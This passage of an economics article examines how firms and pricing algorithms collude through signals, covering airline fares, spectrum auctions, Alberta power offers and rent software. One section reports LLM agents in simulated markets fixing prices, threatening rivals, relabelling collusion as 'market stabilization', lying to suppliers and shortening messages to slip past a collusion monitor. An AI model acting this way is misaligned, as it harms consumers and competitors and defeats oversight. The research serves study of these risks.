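3. It filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same footnote code and end date.

A Delta pricing employee called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their stated end date. Return tickets between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

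The codes also made airlines less likely to mistake a punishment for a fresh attempt to undercut. Airlines could already see each other's current fares, but with thousands of routes and constant changes, that mistake was easy to make. As the Department of Justice argued, the other airlines could see from a label on the punishing fare what it was for, so they had less reason to retaliate in turn.

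The dates airlines filed for their fares were wrong 54% of the time, and 28% of the time a fare was still on sale at least 15 days after it was supposed to end. This weakens a defence the airlines could have offered, that the dates were a service to travellers. Travel agents' screens showed one route at a time and left out the footnote codes, while the airlines ran programs that sorted all the filings by code and date.

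### What the settlement changed

United and USAir settled first, and the other six airlines and ATP accepted similar terms in March 1994. The decree was to last ten years.

| Practice | Rule under the 1994 decree |
|---|---|
| Start dates for future fares | Not allowed |
| End dates | Allowed for promotions advertised to the public, and to match another airline's fare |
| Codes that link fares on different routes | Not allowed |
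| Filing a higher fare beside an identical lower one as a signal | Not allowed |
| ATP showing changes to airlines before reservation systems | Not allowed |
| General public statements about future fares | Allowed without effective dates or specific amounts for particular routes |
| Using public information on rivals' fares | Allowed |

The decree therefore made it harder for airlines to negotiate, but they could still detect a fare cut almost as easily as before. The Department accepted that some coordination was inevitable when a few airlines served a route and all of them had to publish their fares.

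The economist Amalia Miller, in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010), found that airline fares fell in response to the investigation and rose again after the settlement. The airlines may have been careful only while the case was open, or they may have learned to coordinate through the current fares they could still watch. In either case, a ban on announcements may not be enough by itself.

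### Public statements as signals

The decree let an airline say publicly that rising costs would probably push fares up. The Department thought such statements too general to help airlines coordinate. Executives often say similar things to investors on earnings calls, and competitors can listen too. An executive who says the company will hold its prices if the rest of the industry does the same comes close to proposing an agreement.

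Investor statements are harder to regulate than footnote codes because investors have a use for them. They also carry some risk, since a company that misleads its shareholders may face a lawsuit. However, they seldom name a price, so they probably work better for agreeing on the direction of a price change than on a specific price.

A European case involved much more specific public announcements. Container shipping lines used to publish planned rate increases on their websites and in the trade press, usually weeks before they were due to take effect. The European Commission was concerned that these notices gave customers little information about the full price and let the lines test each other's intentions. In 2016 it accepted commitments from fourteen lines, without finding that they had broken the law. The lines agreed to publish the main elements of the total price no more than 31 days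 ahead and to treat the published figures as maximum prices.

A maximum price protects customers from paying more than the announced rate, but a shipping line can still announce an increase and cancel it if the others don't follow. The 31-day limit seems more useful against coordination, because it leaves less time for rounds of proposals.

### Language-model sellers that can send messages

Language models can write to each other directly, whereas airlines had to convey their proposals through dates and codes. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of letting models do this in a market where buyers post bids, sellers post asks (asking prices), and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask.

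In each of 20 sessions, five sellers and five buyers, all run by GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and an agent could trade one lot per round. The trade price was halfway between the matched bid and ask. Every agent saw the current bids and asks, those of the last five rounds, and past trades. In ten of the sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not suggest what to write.

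One seller opened by urging the others to "hold firm on higher asks for now", saying that buyers might raise their bids if the sellers did not undercut each other too quickly. When sellers could exchange messages, the average ask stayed above $90 and their asks grew more alike. Without messages, asks were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds.

The effect on actual trades was less clear. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while the sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that sellers who could exchange messages sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, while those who couldn't sold about 79. The sellers with messages held out for high prices, which the buyers, who were also language models, often refused to pay.

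Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would clear this market. A price above $90 means that sellers got more than half of the gains from trade, which is weaker evidence of collusion than a price above the one-shot Nash level in the standard test market.

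All the other treatments allowed messages. In one set, the buyers were a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers varied the sellers. The last four rows of the table use GPT-4.1 throughout.

| Sellers and conditions | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |
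| No added pressure | $90.52 | $451 |
| Oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Urgency | $96.26 | $378 |
| Oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 |

Claude sellers lowered their asks more readily to make a trade, but the differences between models were again small compared with the spread across sessions. Oversight and urgency affected price much more clearly.

For oversight, the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their licence if the exchange caught them colluding, and another model scored their messages for collusion. If it gave the highest score, sellers could send at most five characters per message from then on. Some then sent a downward arrow or the word "wait". Prices still fell slightly below those in sessions without messages.

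In the urgency treatment, the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission an agent that did not keep healthy margins, and said that management was tracking the average price of its trades. Sellers were therefore partly being told to keep prices high, and could comply by trading rarely at a good price. When the researchers combined the urgency and warning treatments, the warning had almost no effect on price.

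### How much messages add to visible prices

Sellers in the double auction saw every ask whether or not they could exchange messages, so the sessions without messages show what they achieved by observing prices alone. With $90 as the competitive benchmark and $100 as the monopoly benchmark, messages raised the price index from −0.23 to 0.05.

Visible prices had a larger effect in the standard test market, where they raised the index for Bichler and colleagues' agents from 0.56 to 0.97. Two sellers in that market could get close to the monopoly price without messages, so messages could have added little. In the double auction, which had five sellers and buyers who bargained, seeing asks did not keep prices high. Messages probably matter most in markets like that, where several sellers have to settle on a price and seeing prices is not enough. A proper test would switch messages and visible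 prices on and off separately in one market, which neither experiment did.

A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes an auction in which three sellers and three buyers saw past trades but not each other's live bids. They could send private messages to anyone, and sellers from all 13 models tested used these messages to propose minimum prices or take turns at winning. A judge model, o3, scored each game for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for the least collusive model to 75% for the most collusive.

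These percentages need some caution because o3, the judge, was also one of the models being judged. When the researchers blocked messages between sellers, some sellers made deals with buyers instead, and the judge scored those as collusion too. In one deal, a seller would ask 40 and a buyer would bid 64 so that they traded at 52. This shut out other traders, but it was not a cartel of sellers.

### Simulated shops that email their competitors

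The double auction lasted 30 rounds, and agents could do little except trade and talk. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a longer simulation in which collusion is one option among many. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. According to its prompt, only its final bank balance counts. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They may email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

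In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and had written "My pricing coordination worked!" In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 noticed a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that the rules did not forbid coordination, and agreed to it by email. It then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It often threatened rivals that cut their prices, warning one that it would "bleed out first" in a price war and asking it to restore the agreed prices. Like the airlines' filings, these messages both fixed a price and identified a punishment in advance.

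Models in the same market differed in how readily they colluded. Across five Arena runs in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which accounts for part of the difference.

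In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It finished behind both rivals in the Arena, including GPT-5.5, which had stayed out of the cartels. That fits the theory that a seller gains by staying out of a cartel while others keep their prices up, although final balances also depend on how well a model buys and stocks goods.

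Agreements could also collapse immediately. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a summer contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 emailed each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, summarising a TechCrunch report).

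If three sellers at $2.15 split the customers equally, each earns about 22 cents per customer who comes to the location. A seller that takes every customer at $2.14 earns 64 cents. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller that undercuts the others by a cent can expect to earn close to 64 cents. Sol knew from the emails exactly which price to undercut.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either, though all three newer models still lied to suppliers. These models played only four games, against each other, so a model that refused to collude may not have faced a rival that kept proposing it. Models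 also sometimes recognise that they are in a simulation. Opus 4.8 used this to excuse collusion, but it also avoided colluding when it suspected that the simulation was programmed to penalise it.

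## What auctions reveal to bidding agents

The vending agents could email one another at any time. Bidders in an auction usually know only what the auctioneer publishes, so the auctioneer alone decides how transparent the market is.

Buyers who collude in an auction bid low, so the seller earns less. In a procurement auction or an electricity market, the bidders are the sellers, so they collude by asking for high prices. After each auction, the organiser can publish almost nothing or almost everything.

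| What a bidder learns afterwards | Help in finding a better bid | Help in colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it won | Little: it learns only about the bid it made | Two bidders can take turns winning |
| The winner's name | No more than that | Several bidders can take turns and notice who won out of turn |
| The minimum bid that would have won | A lot: it can work out what every other bid would have earned | Little, if it faces many changing rivals |
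| All bids, without names | A lot | Bidders may recognise one another by habits or codes |
| All bids, with names | A lot | A bidder can see which rival broke ranks and punish it elsewhere |

### Why first-price bidders settled low

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) first studies auctions that disclose almost nothing to bidders. Two Q-learning programs bid in a million successive auctions for an item worth 1 to each. They chose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95, and after each auction, each program learned only what its own bid had earned. Neither kept a record of past bids, so neither could punish the other for an earlier bid.

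Some of the auctions were first-price, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Others were second-price, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In a one-off auction of either kind, competition should push bids to 0.95 or just below. Over 1,000 runs of each, the second-price auctions brought in 0.95 on average, but the first-price auctions brought in only 0.24. That first-price average is about 0.79 on an elevation index for bids, with 0.95 as the competitive benchmark and 0.05 as full collusion.

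The theory of reward and punishment does not predict this gap. If bidders see both bids and punish a defector forever, they can sustain bids of 0.05 with a discount factor of about 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction.

The two formats differ in how the programs behave after an experiment. In a first-price auction, they fall into spontaneous coupling, the cycle that Banchio and Mantegazza found in pricing. Suppose both bid 0.30, so that each earns 0.35 on average. One then tries 0.35 and earns 0.65, and its losing rival soon raises its own bid to match. Each now earns only 0.325 on average, less than its old estimate for 0.30, and their bids eventually drift back down.

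In a second-price auction, a program that raises its bid from 0.30 to 0.80 still pays only its rival's bid of 0.30, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid again. The rival can then win only by bidding at least 0.80. Bids therefore rise to 0.95.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. When they started both kinds of auction at bids of 0.40, second-price bids climbed back up while first-price bids stayed low. Letting the programs experiment only with neighbouring bids made little difference. When they gave the programs an artificial tendency to try lower bids, second-price bids also settled below the competitive level, which supports their account. Adding a third bidder made low first-price bids harder to sustain at the usual discount factor of 0.99, but the low bids returned at 0.999.

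### The minimum bid to win

In 2019 Google moved its Ad Manager auctions for display advertising from second-price to first-price rules. At the same time it began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. Losers therefore learn what is essentially the winning bid, and the winner learns the highest losing bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their first-price programs the same number. This number makes the programs full-information learners, which can update their estimates for all 19 bids after every auction. They can do this, for example, when both have moved from 0.30 to 0.35.

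| Bid | Estimate without feedback | What the bid would earn against 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35, left over from when both bid 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.40 | Out of date | 0.60 |

Without feedback, the programs estimate that 0.30 is better than 0.35 and lower their bids again. With feedback showing that 0.30 would have lost, each program keeps lowering its estimate for that bid and raising its estimate for 0.40. Once both bid 0.40, the same calculation leads them to 0.45. Bids stop rising at 0.90, where each program earns 0.05 on average, because a certain win at 0.95 would earn no more. In 500 simulations, bids ended close to this level.

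This result is the clearest evidence that disclosure can reduce collusion, but it depends on bidders learning very little. The minimum bid to win shows a bidder how it should have bid, but not who made the competing bid, how that rival bid in earlier auctions or what else the rival wants to buy. A bidder would need such facts to identify and punish a rival that had stopped colluding. In an advertising auction with many bidders, the best competing bid may come from a different advertiser each time.

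With only two bidders, most of this protection disappears. Each knows that the other bid is its rival's, so a program that stores the bids soon has the rival's whole history. Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge that bidders could switch to programs that store the last pair of bids, as the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues store the last pair of prices, and use the same data to collude. The competitive result holds for programs that use each bid to revise their estimates and then discard it.

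Withholding the number would not prevent every scheme either. Bidders who take turns winning need to know only who won, and two bidders can always tell that from their own results. With the 19 possible bids in the experiment, they can sustain this rotation if their discount factor is at least 0.63 under first-price rules and 0.03 under second-price rules. In the second-price version, the bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95 but pays its rival's bid of 0.05. To win out of turn, the rival would have to match the 0.95 bid and pay that amount.

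It is also uncertain how far the simulations apply to real bidding software. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeats the first-price experiment and finds that the low bids depend on the programs' initial estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz set very high. Bids also rose significantly when a Q-learner faced Exp3, a bandit learner, instead of a copy of itself.

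In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied many features of the auctions and the bidding programs at once. With Q-learners and constant values, the payment rule hardly affected revenue, while the number of bidders shifted it by about 11% of the average. The number of bidders also mattered far more than any of the program features Rawat varied, such as whether the programs updated one estimate or all of them. This suggests that attracting another bidder may do more for a seller than improving feedback, though it does not contradict the feedback result.

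Rawat also points out that large advertising platforms mostly rely on budget pacing, in which software spreads a fixed budget over many auctions. With pacing programs, first-price auctions earned more than second-price ones. A pacing program may bid low because its budget is running out, and disclosing the minimum winning bid would probably do little to change that.

### Language-model bidders

Fish and colleagues ran a version of the two-bidder first-price auction with GPT-4, in 24 runs of 300 auctions each. In the prompts, they reminded some agents that lower bids mean lower payments, and others that higher bids win more often. The first group often bid well below the item's value and earned an average profit of 11.5% of that value per auction, which is what two bidders would earn by both bidding 77% of the value. The second group bid almost the full value and earned 0.6%. Even the first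 group was far from full collusion, which could earn each bidder about 50%.

After each auction, every agent in these runs learned the minimum bid that would have won. Its prompt listed the last 100 auctions in order, with the winning bid if it had lost and the bid that would have been enough if it had won. Each agent could therefore work out nearly all of its only rival's bids. The same feedback made Q-learners without memory compete, but these agents still bid low, as Banchio and Skrzypacz feared bidders with a memory would. Because every agent received the feedback, the experiment cannot show whether it raised bids, lowered them or made no difference.

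Low bids from a language model can also be mistakes. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared five models with people across seven auction settings. In second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is always best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid below it. The reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value. A test for collusion among language models therefore needs to measure how they bid when collusion is impossible.

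*InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) varied what language-model bidders knew about the value of the item. Ten GPT-4o agents bid in second-price auctions. Some learned their exact value, while others learned only that they ranked among the high-value bidders, sometimes with the average value for that group. Bids moved away from the truthful level when agents knew only their rank, and became steadier when they also knew the group average. The auctioneer earned most by giving the highest-value bidders both their rank and the group average. The agents had no record of earlier auctions, so they could not reward or punish each other's past behaviour.

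Other experiments hold disclosure fixed. In the test market of *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), every seller always learns who won each customer, with what product and at what price. One language model competes against three sellers that follow simple pricing rules, so it has no second model to collude with. Agrawal and colleagues varied whether traders could message each other but left all bids visible. Nobody yet seems to have varied what language-model bidders learn about each other's past bids. In pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues, sellers competed harder when rivals' prices were hidden, which suggests that seeing past bids would help language-model bidders keep bids low.

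### Codes in the US spectrum auctions

People have colluded through published bids for decades, and the best-documented case involves American radio licences. From August 1996 to January 1997 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 local markets. Bidding on all of them ran at the same time, in rounds, until nobody wanted to raise any bid. After every round the FCC published each bid and the bidder's name.

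Bidders could name any amount in whole dollars above the minimum. Since bids often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, the last three digits cost almost nothing, and some bidders used them to write market numbers. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, reconstruct a contest between US West and McLeod over Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378:

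1. The two companies outbid each other for Rochester in rounds 52 to 59.
2. In round 59, US West also bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 since round 24. The last three digits told McLeod why.
3. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000, but in round 62 it bid for Rochester again.
4. In round 64, US West raised its bid for Rochester and bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, another licence that McLeod held. McLeod paid to recover Marshalltown and stopped bidding for Rochester.

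The punishment forced McLeod to raise its bids on those two Iowa licences by $71,000. US West also attacked McLeod in several other markets.

Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids for this kind of retaliation and confirmed 37 episodes. Bidders used market numbers as codes in 23 episodes and won the licence they wanted in 12 of those. They retaliated without a code in the other 14 and succeeded in 7. The codes thus made little difference to the success rate, although the sample is small and coded bids were easier to find. A bidder that lost a licence to a named rival just after outbidding that rival elsewhere could infer the message without a code.

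Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly. They won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks of licences open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Yet the licences that bidders won after retaliating were not noticeably cheap. Cramton and Schwartz argue that bidders retaliated where competition was fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation could lower prices even in markets where nobody retaliated. That seems plausible, but the six companies that chose to signal may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as skill at finding cheap licences, so the price gap is an uncertain measure of the harm.

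In 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against Mercury PCS, one of the six, for the trailing digits in its bids. It then made bidders choose from a short menu of preset increments, so they had no spare digits to use for messages. For its 2008 auction of the 700 MHz band, it also withheld bidders' names until the bidding had closed, but still published the amounts. Hiding names probably did more to prevent retaliation than removing the digits, since bidders had retaliated about as successfully without codes.

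Das, Sarkar and Jadhav (2026) argue in *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency* that bidders can divide a market even when they cannot see losing bids. On eNAM, India's online crop market, traders see how much produce has recently arrived and sold. A trader who expects more supply can let a rival take today's lot cheaply and wait for the next. The researchers lacked full bid histories, so they had to infer coordination from completed sales. Lots in the two West Bengal markets they studied attracted only one to seven bids, so low prices might also be due to few traders turning up.

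### Alberta's anonymous offers

Removing names works less well when a few large bidders compete every hour. In Alberta's wholesale electricity market, power companies offer blocks of electricity at prices from $0 to $999.99 per megawatt-hour. The system operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. A company that raises some of its offers may therefore earn more on everything else it sells.

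Until May 2017, the operator published the Historical Trading Report about ten minutes after each hour. The report listed every price and quantity offered in that hour, but not who had offered them. The operator released the names 60 days later, so companies could check their guesses about who had made each offer. Companies could revise their own offers until two hours before delivery, so one that read its rivals' offers for the hour starting at 5:00 at 6:10 could first respond in the hour starting at 9:00.

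Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018) single out two companies' offers in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*. One of the companies was TransCanada, whose offer prices ended in cents that depended on the day of the month. On the first, the endings were .06, .15, .24 and so on in steps of nine cents. On the second, they were .07, .16, .25 and so on, and the cycle restarted after seven days. About 86% of TransCanada's offers above $100 fitted the pattern. A rival that attributed every matching offer to TransCanada would have been right 82% to 87% of the time.

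Capital Power sometimes offered several blocks of electricity at prices exactly $1 apart, such as $936, $937 and $938. ATCO, another large supplier, could have recognised these offers with 80% accuracy, but the other large companies would have been right only about a third of the time. Capital Power used the pattern in about 10% of hours, and its offers were higher when it did. In peak hours, it offered over 75% of its electricity below $800 without the pattern, but only about 45% with it. The average market price was only 6% higher in peak hours with the pattern, and demand also tended to be higher on days when the pattern appeared.

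Companies' offers were sometimes recognisable even without a code. ATCO made 89% of the offers above $100 that were for exactly 46 megawatt-hours, possibly because of the size of its generating units. Many sellers remain recognisable in such a list even after the operator deletes their names.

The patterns revealed who was bidding, but recognising a rival falls well short of colluding with it, and it is much less clear that companies used the patterns to communicate. Brown and colleagues found evidence that two large companies adjusted their offers with the delay expected if they were reading the report, and that one of them responded differently to different rivals. But according to a later summary of the study, listed on Future Energy Systems' *Capacity Market Design* page in June 2018, there was limited evidence of a different response when a company used its special pattern.

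The patterns in the companies' offers faded while the operator was still publishing the offers. In August 2013, Alberta's Market Surveillance Administrator alleged that companies were tagging their offers and using the operator's report to push up prices. TransCanada's pattern ended that month and had not returned by the end of 2016. Capital Power's pattern became rare after mid-2014. The timing suggests that the companies either used the patterns deliberately or did not want to explain them.

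In May 2017 a majority of the Alberta Utilities Commission ordered an end to the report. The majority concluded that publishing it had, in certain conditions, helped companies exercise market power and led to uncompetitive prices. It also thought companies could use the data to signal to each other, but did not find that they had coordinated in any specific instance.

A large supplier can profit from knowing its rivals' offers without coordinating with them. It can work out how far to raise its own price before a cheaper offer displaces it, and Alberta's rules allowed companies to do this on their own. Information about rivals' bids moves a bidder towards its best one-off response. For a supplier that Alberta cannot do without, that response may be to ask for much more than its costs. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs made the same kind of calculation but competed, because the best response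 in their auction was to outbid the rival.

Brown and colleagues could not test whether prices fell after May 2017 because their data stop at the end of 2016. A simple comparison of prices before and after would be hard to interpret anyway, because the province had announced a redesign of the market in November 2016 and smaller suppliers' share of capacity had grown from 23% to 31% since 2010. Ending publication may also have made prices harder to forecast, because companies could have used the offers to predict them. Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2025) examine this possibility in *Wholesale Price Prediction*.

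Much of the evidence at the Commission's hearing compared actual prices with what they would have been if companies had kept their first offers. That comparison probably misstates the report's effect, because a company that knew it could not react to its rivals would have made a different first offer.

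## Pooled private data and shared pricing software

Alberta's power companies read their rivals' offers and then decided for themselves what to charge. American landlords who use RealPage's rent-setting software instead send the company their own non-public data, mostly without seeing their rivals' data. The software combines it with other landlords' data and recommends a rent, so rival landlords get pricing advice from the same program. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage over this in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. Similar software for hotels has also led to antitrust cases.

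### From a landlord's records to a recommended rent

RealPage has not published its formula. The outline below covers its main products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, and is based on the company's statements and the Department's complaint, which Sugaya and Wolitzky quote at length.

1. Landlords supply the rents in signed leases and their occupancy rates. RealPage also makes more than 50,000 phone calls a month, in which landlords, including some that don't use its pricing tools, disclose occupancy, discounts and the rents that tenants actually pay.
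2. RealPage pools and anonymises rents to help estimate how strongly demand reacts to price.
3. The program combines that estimate with a forecast of supply and demand, and calculates a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease.
4. The building's manager accepts the rents or reviews them.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, cite a ProPublica report that managers accept 80% to 90% of recommendations. According to the complaint, RealPage made recommendations hard to refuse, so the high acceptance rate may not simply mean that the advice served each landlord well. RealPage encouraged landlords to turn on automatic acceptance, and it let managers accept rents in bulk but reject them only one at a time. A manager who tried to override a rent had to deal with a RealPage "pricing advisor", who could take the disagreement to a regional manager.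 The software also had "guardrails" that reduced or removed some of the price cuts its model had calculated, even where a cut might have been in the landlord's interest.

RealPage gives a milder account in its *Revenue Management FAQs* (2022). It says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents, and that "revenue optimization" differs from "rent maximization".

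The rents the program recommends depend heavily on how it measures demand's response to price. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%. If all the apartment buildings in their data raised rents by 1% together, they would lose only 1.3%, because tenants would have fewer cheaper buildings to move to. A program that used the smaller number would recommend much higher rents to everyone. Outsiders do not know which number RealPage's program uses.

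### Four possible sources of harm

Rent-setting software has at least four features that could raise rents, though critics often treat it as one problem. Only two of these features depend on pooled data.

| Feature | How it could raise rents | Without pooled private data |
|---|---|---|
| Better demand forecasts | Landlords raise rents sooner in a boom, though they also cut them sooner in a slump | Weaker, since each landlord would have only its own records and public data |
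| Rivals' non-public rents | The program can detect and answer a discount that rivals could not see | Mostly gone |
| A common algorithm | One program can choose all its clients' rents to maximise their joint profit | Still possible |
| Pressure to accept advice | A landlord finds it harder to undercut the others | Still possible |

Better forecasts are not anticompetitive in themselves, and they help tenants in a slump. But pooling rivals' non-public rents can help landlords collude because it exposes secret price cuts, which Stigler argued make collusion hard to sustain. A free month for new tenants is one such cut. A vendor that collects the rents people actually pay can detect it, and the vendor's software can respond for the other landlords without telling them about it.

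### What rents in US apartment buildings show

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination in rents, using yearly rent and occupancy data for 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They searched archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019, companies using the software managed 34% of the apartments in the data and included the 20 largest management companies.

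If the software only helps landlords respond faster to changes in demand, its users should charge less than other landlords in a slump and fill more apartments. If it coordinates them, they should charge more and fill fewer whether demand is weak or strong. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users charged less and had higher occupancy, which is strong evidence of faster responses. In the recovery they charged more and had more vacancies, as we would expect under either explanation.

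A comparison between neighbourhoods gives a better hint of coordination. Until the end of 2017 RealPage had a large competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it then bought but ran separately. Landlords using one company's software charged more, and had more empty apartments, where more of the buildings around them used the same software. If the software only made landlords respond faster, rents and occupancy would move in the same direction. The share of neighbours using the other company's software had no significant effect. However, unobserved differences in costs could also produce this pattern.

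To deal with costs, the researchers estimated tenants' demand in ten cities and calculated two markups for each landlord: the one it would choose to maximise its own profit, and the one it would choose to maximise the joint profit of all landlords using the same software. Subtracting a markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. For example, a rent of $1,400 might imply a cost of $970 if landlords compete and $945 if they coordinate. A building's markup depends on how many similar buildings are nearby, but its costs should not. If the implied costs vary with the number of similar buildings, the assumed markup is probably wrong.

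For 2009 to 2017, a model of joint profit maximization fit the data better than a model of competition, both among users of RealPage's software and among users of LRO. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, above the 1.96 threshold for significance. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the merged company in 2018 and 2019, the results did not clearly distinguish full coordination from competition.

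The gap between the two markups averaged $13.60 per apartment per month in 2009 and $24.90 in 2019, or about 2% of the average rent in the data. At about $25 each, the total for the 4.2 million apartments that use the software is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. The paper's annual figure is $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figure. The $25 is the difference between two theoretical markups, not an observed rise in rents after landlords adopted the software. It also leaves out any increases by landlords who don't use the software but can charge more when their competitors do.

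According to the Justice Department's complaint, LRO did not need the same type and quantity of competitors' private data as YieldStar. Yet its users' rents were about as consistent with joint profit maximization as those of YieldStar's users. This suggests that pooled private data may not be necessary for high rents, and that a common program may be enough. A program could raise rents without being designed to coordinate landlords if it underestimated how sensitive tenants are to rent. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the software, mention that a crude statistical estimate could cause this error. Price tests that happen to move in step could also cause it, as in Hansen and colleagues' simulations.

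The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024) estimated the cost of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, and calculated that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily housing used a RealPage algorithm. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that the cost estimate relies on an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, so it is not independent of theirs. In that draft, a building lost 4.8% of its tenants if it alone raised rent by 1%, and all buildings together lost 1.9% if they all did. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised both numbers, so the White House estimate is also out of date.

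### Full buildings as another explanation

In the main reply, *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) model landlords with a fixed number of apartments, where tenants arrive at random and leave after an uncertain time. A landlord who lets an apartment at a low rent now gives up the chance to let it for more later, and so may sensibly leave it empty for a while. A vacancy is therefore not in itself a sign of collusion.

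Managerial Econ's *Algorithmic Pricing Paper by some middling economist* (2026) summarises a study that compares landlords who know only their own occupancy, landlords who know everyone's, and landlords who maximise joint profit. In the study, sharing occupancy data makes competition fiercer because landlords compete over actual vacancies instead of an average. Landlords also gain less from colluding when buildings are nearly full. A full building cannot take in tenants who leave a more expensive one, so the two hardly compete even without collusion. An article on PYMNTS uses this to explain why the markup Calder-Wang and Kim find is so small.

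That explains the size of the markup but does not show that landlords compete. It may not be the main reason the markup is that size. Coordination may gain landlords little mainly because four in five departing tenants choose housing outside Calder-Wang and Kim's data altogether. By their estimates, a 1% rise in rent would lead about six tenants to leave the average building, and only one or two of them would move to another building in the data. Neighbouring buildings could usually take them in, because the average building has 194 apartments and is 93% full, which leaves about 13 empty, although these averages hide buildings that are completely full.

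The reply does expose a gap in the original test, which compares competition with coordination but does not separately consider landlords who share information and still compete. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill that gap. Its method finds which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords were competing, allowing for any information they might have had. If none of those costs is plausible, better information alone cannot explain the rents.

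### Shared data or the vendor's objective

Wang and Ye report that the economist Joseph Harrington argues the harm comes from what the vendor designs its program to maximise, not from shared data. Suppose one vendor advises both sellers in the standard test market and knows all about demand there. From the same data, its program recommends a price of 1.47 if it maximises each client's own profit and 1.92 if it maximises their joint profit.

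A vendor does not always benefit from recommending higher prices. Harrington pointed out in 2022 that when firms decide separately whether to buy the software, they compare their profits with and without it. The vendor may then do best by making that gap as large as possible. High recommended prices can shrink the gap because they also help firms without the software. In the test market, if a client keeps to the monopoly price while a rival without the software undercuts it, the client earns less than it would under competition.

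On the other hand, Calder-Wang and Kim note that coordinated advice becomes more profitable as more landlords sign up, which could help a vendor keep its clients. Some of RealPage's sales talk suggests this too, as the complaint quotes the company as often telling clients that a "rising tide raises all ships". The guardrails against price cuts are also hard to explain if the software was designed only to find each landlord's best rent.

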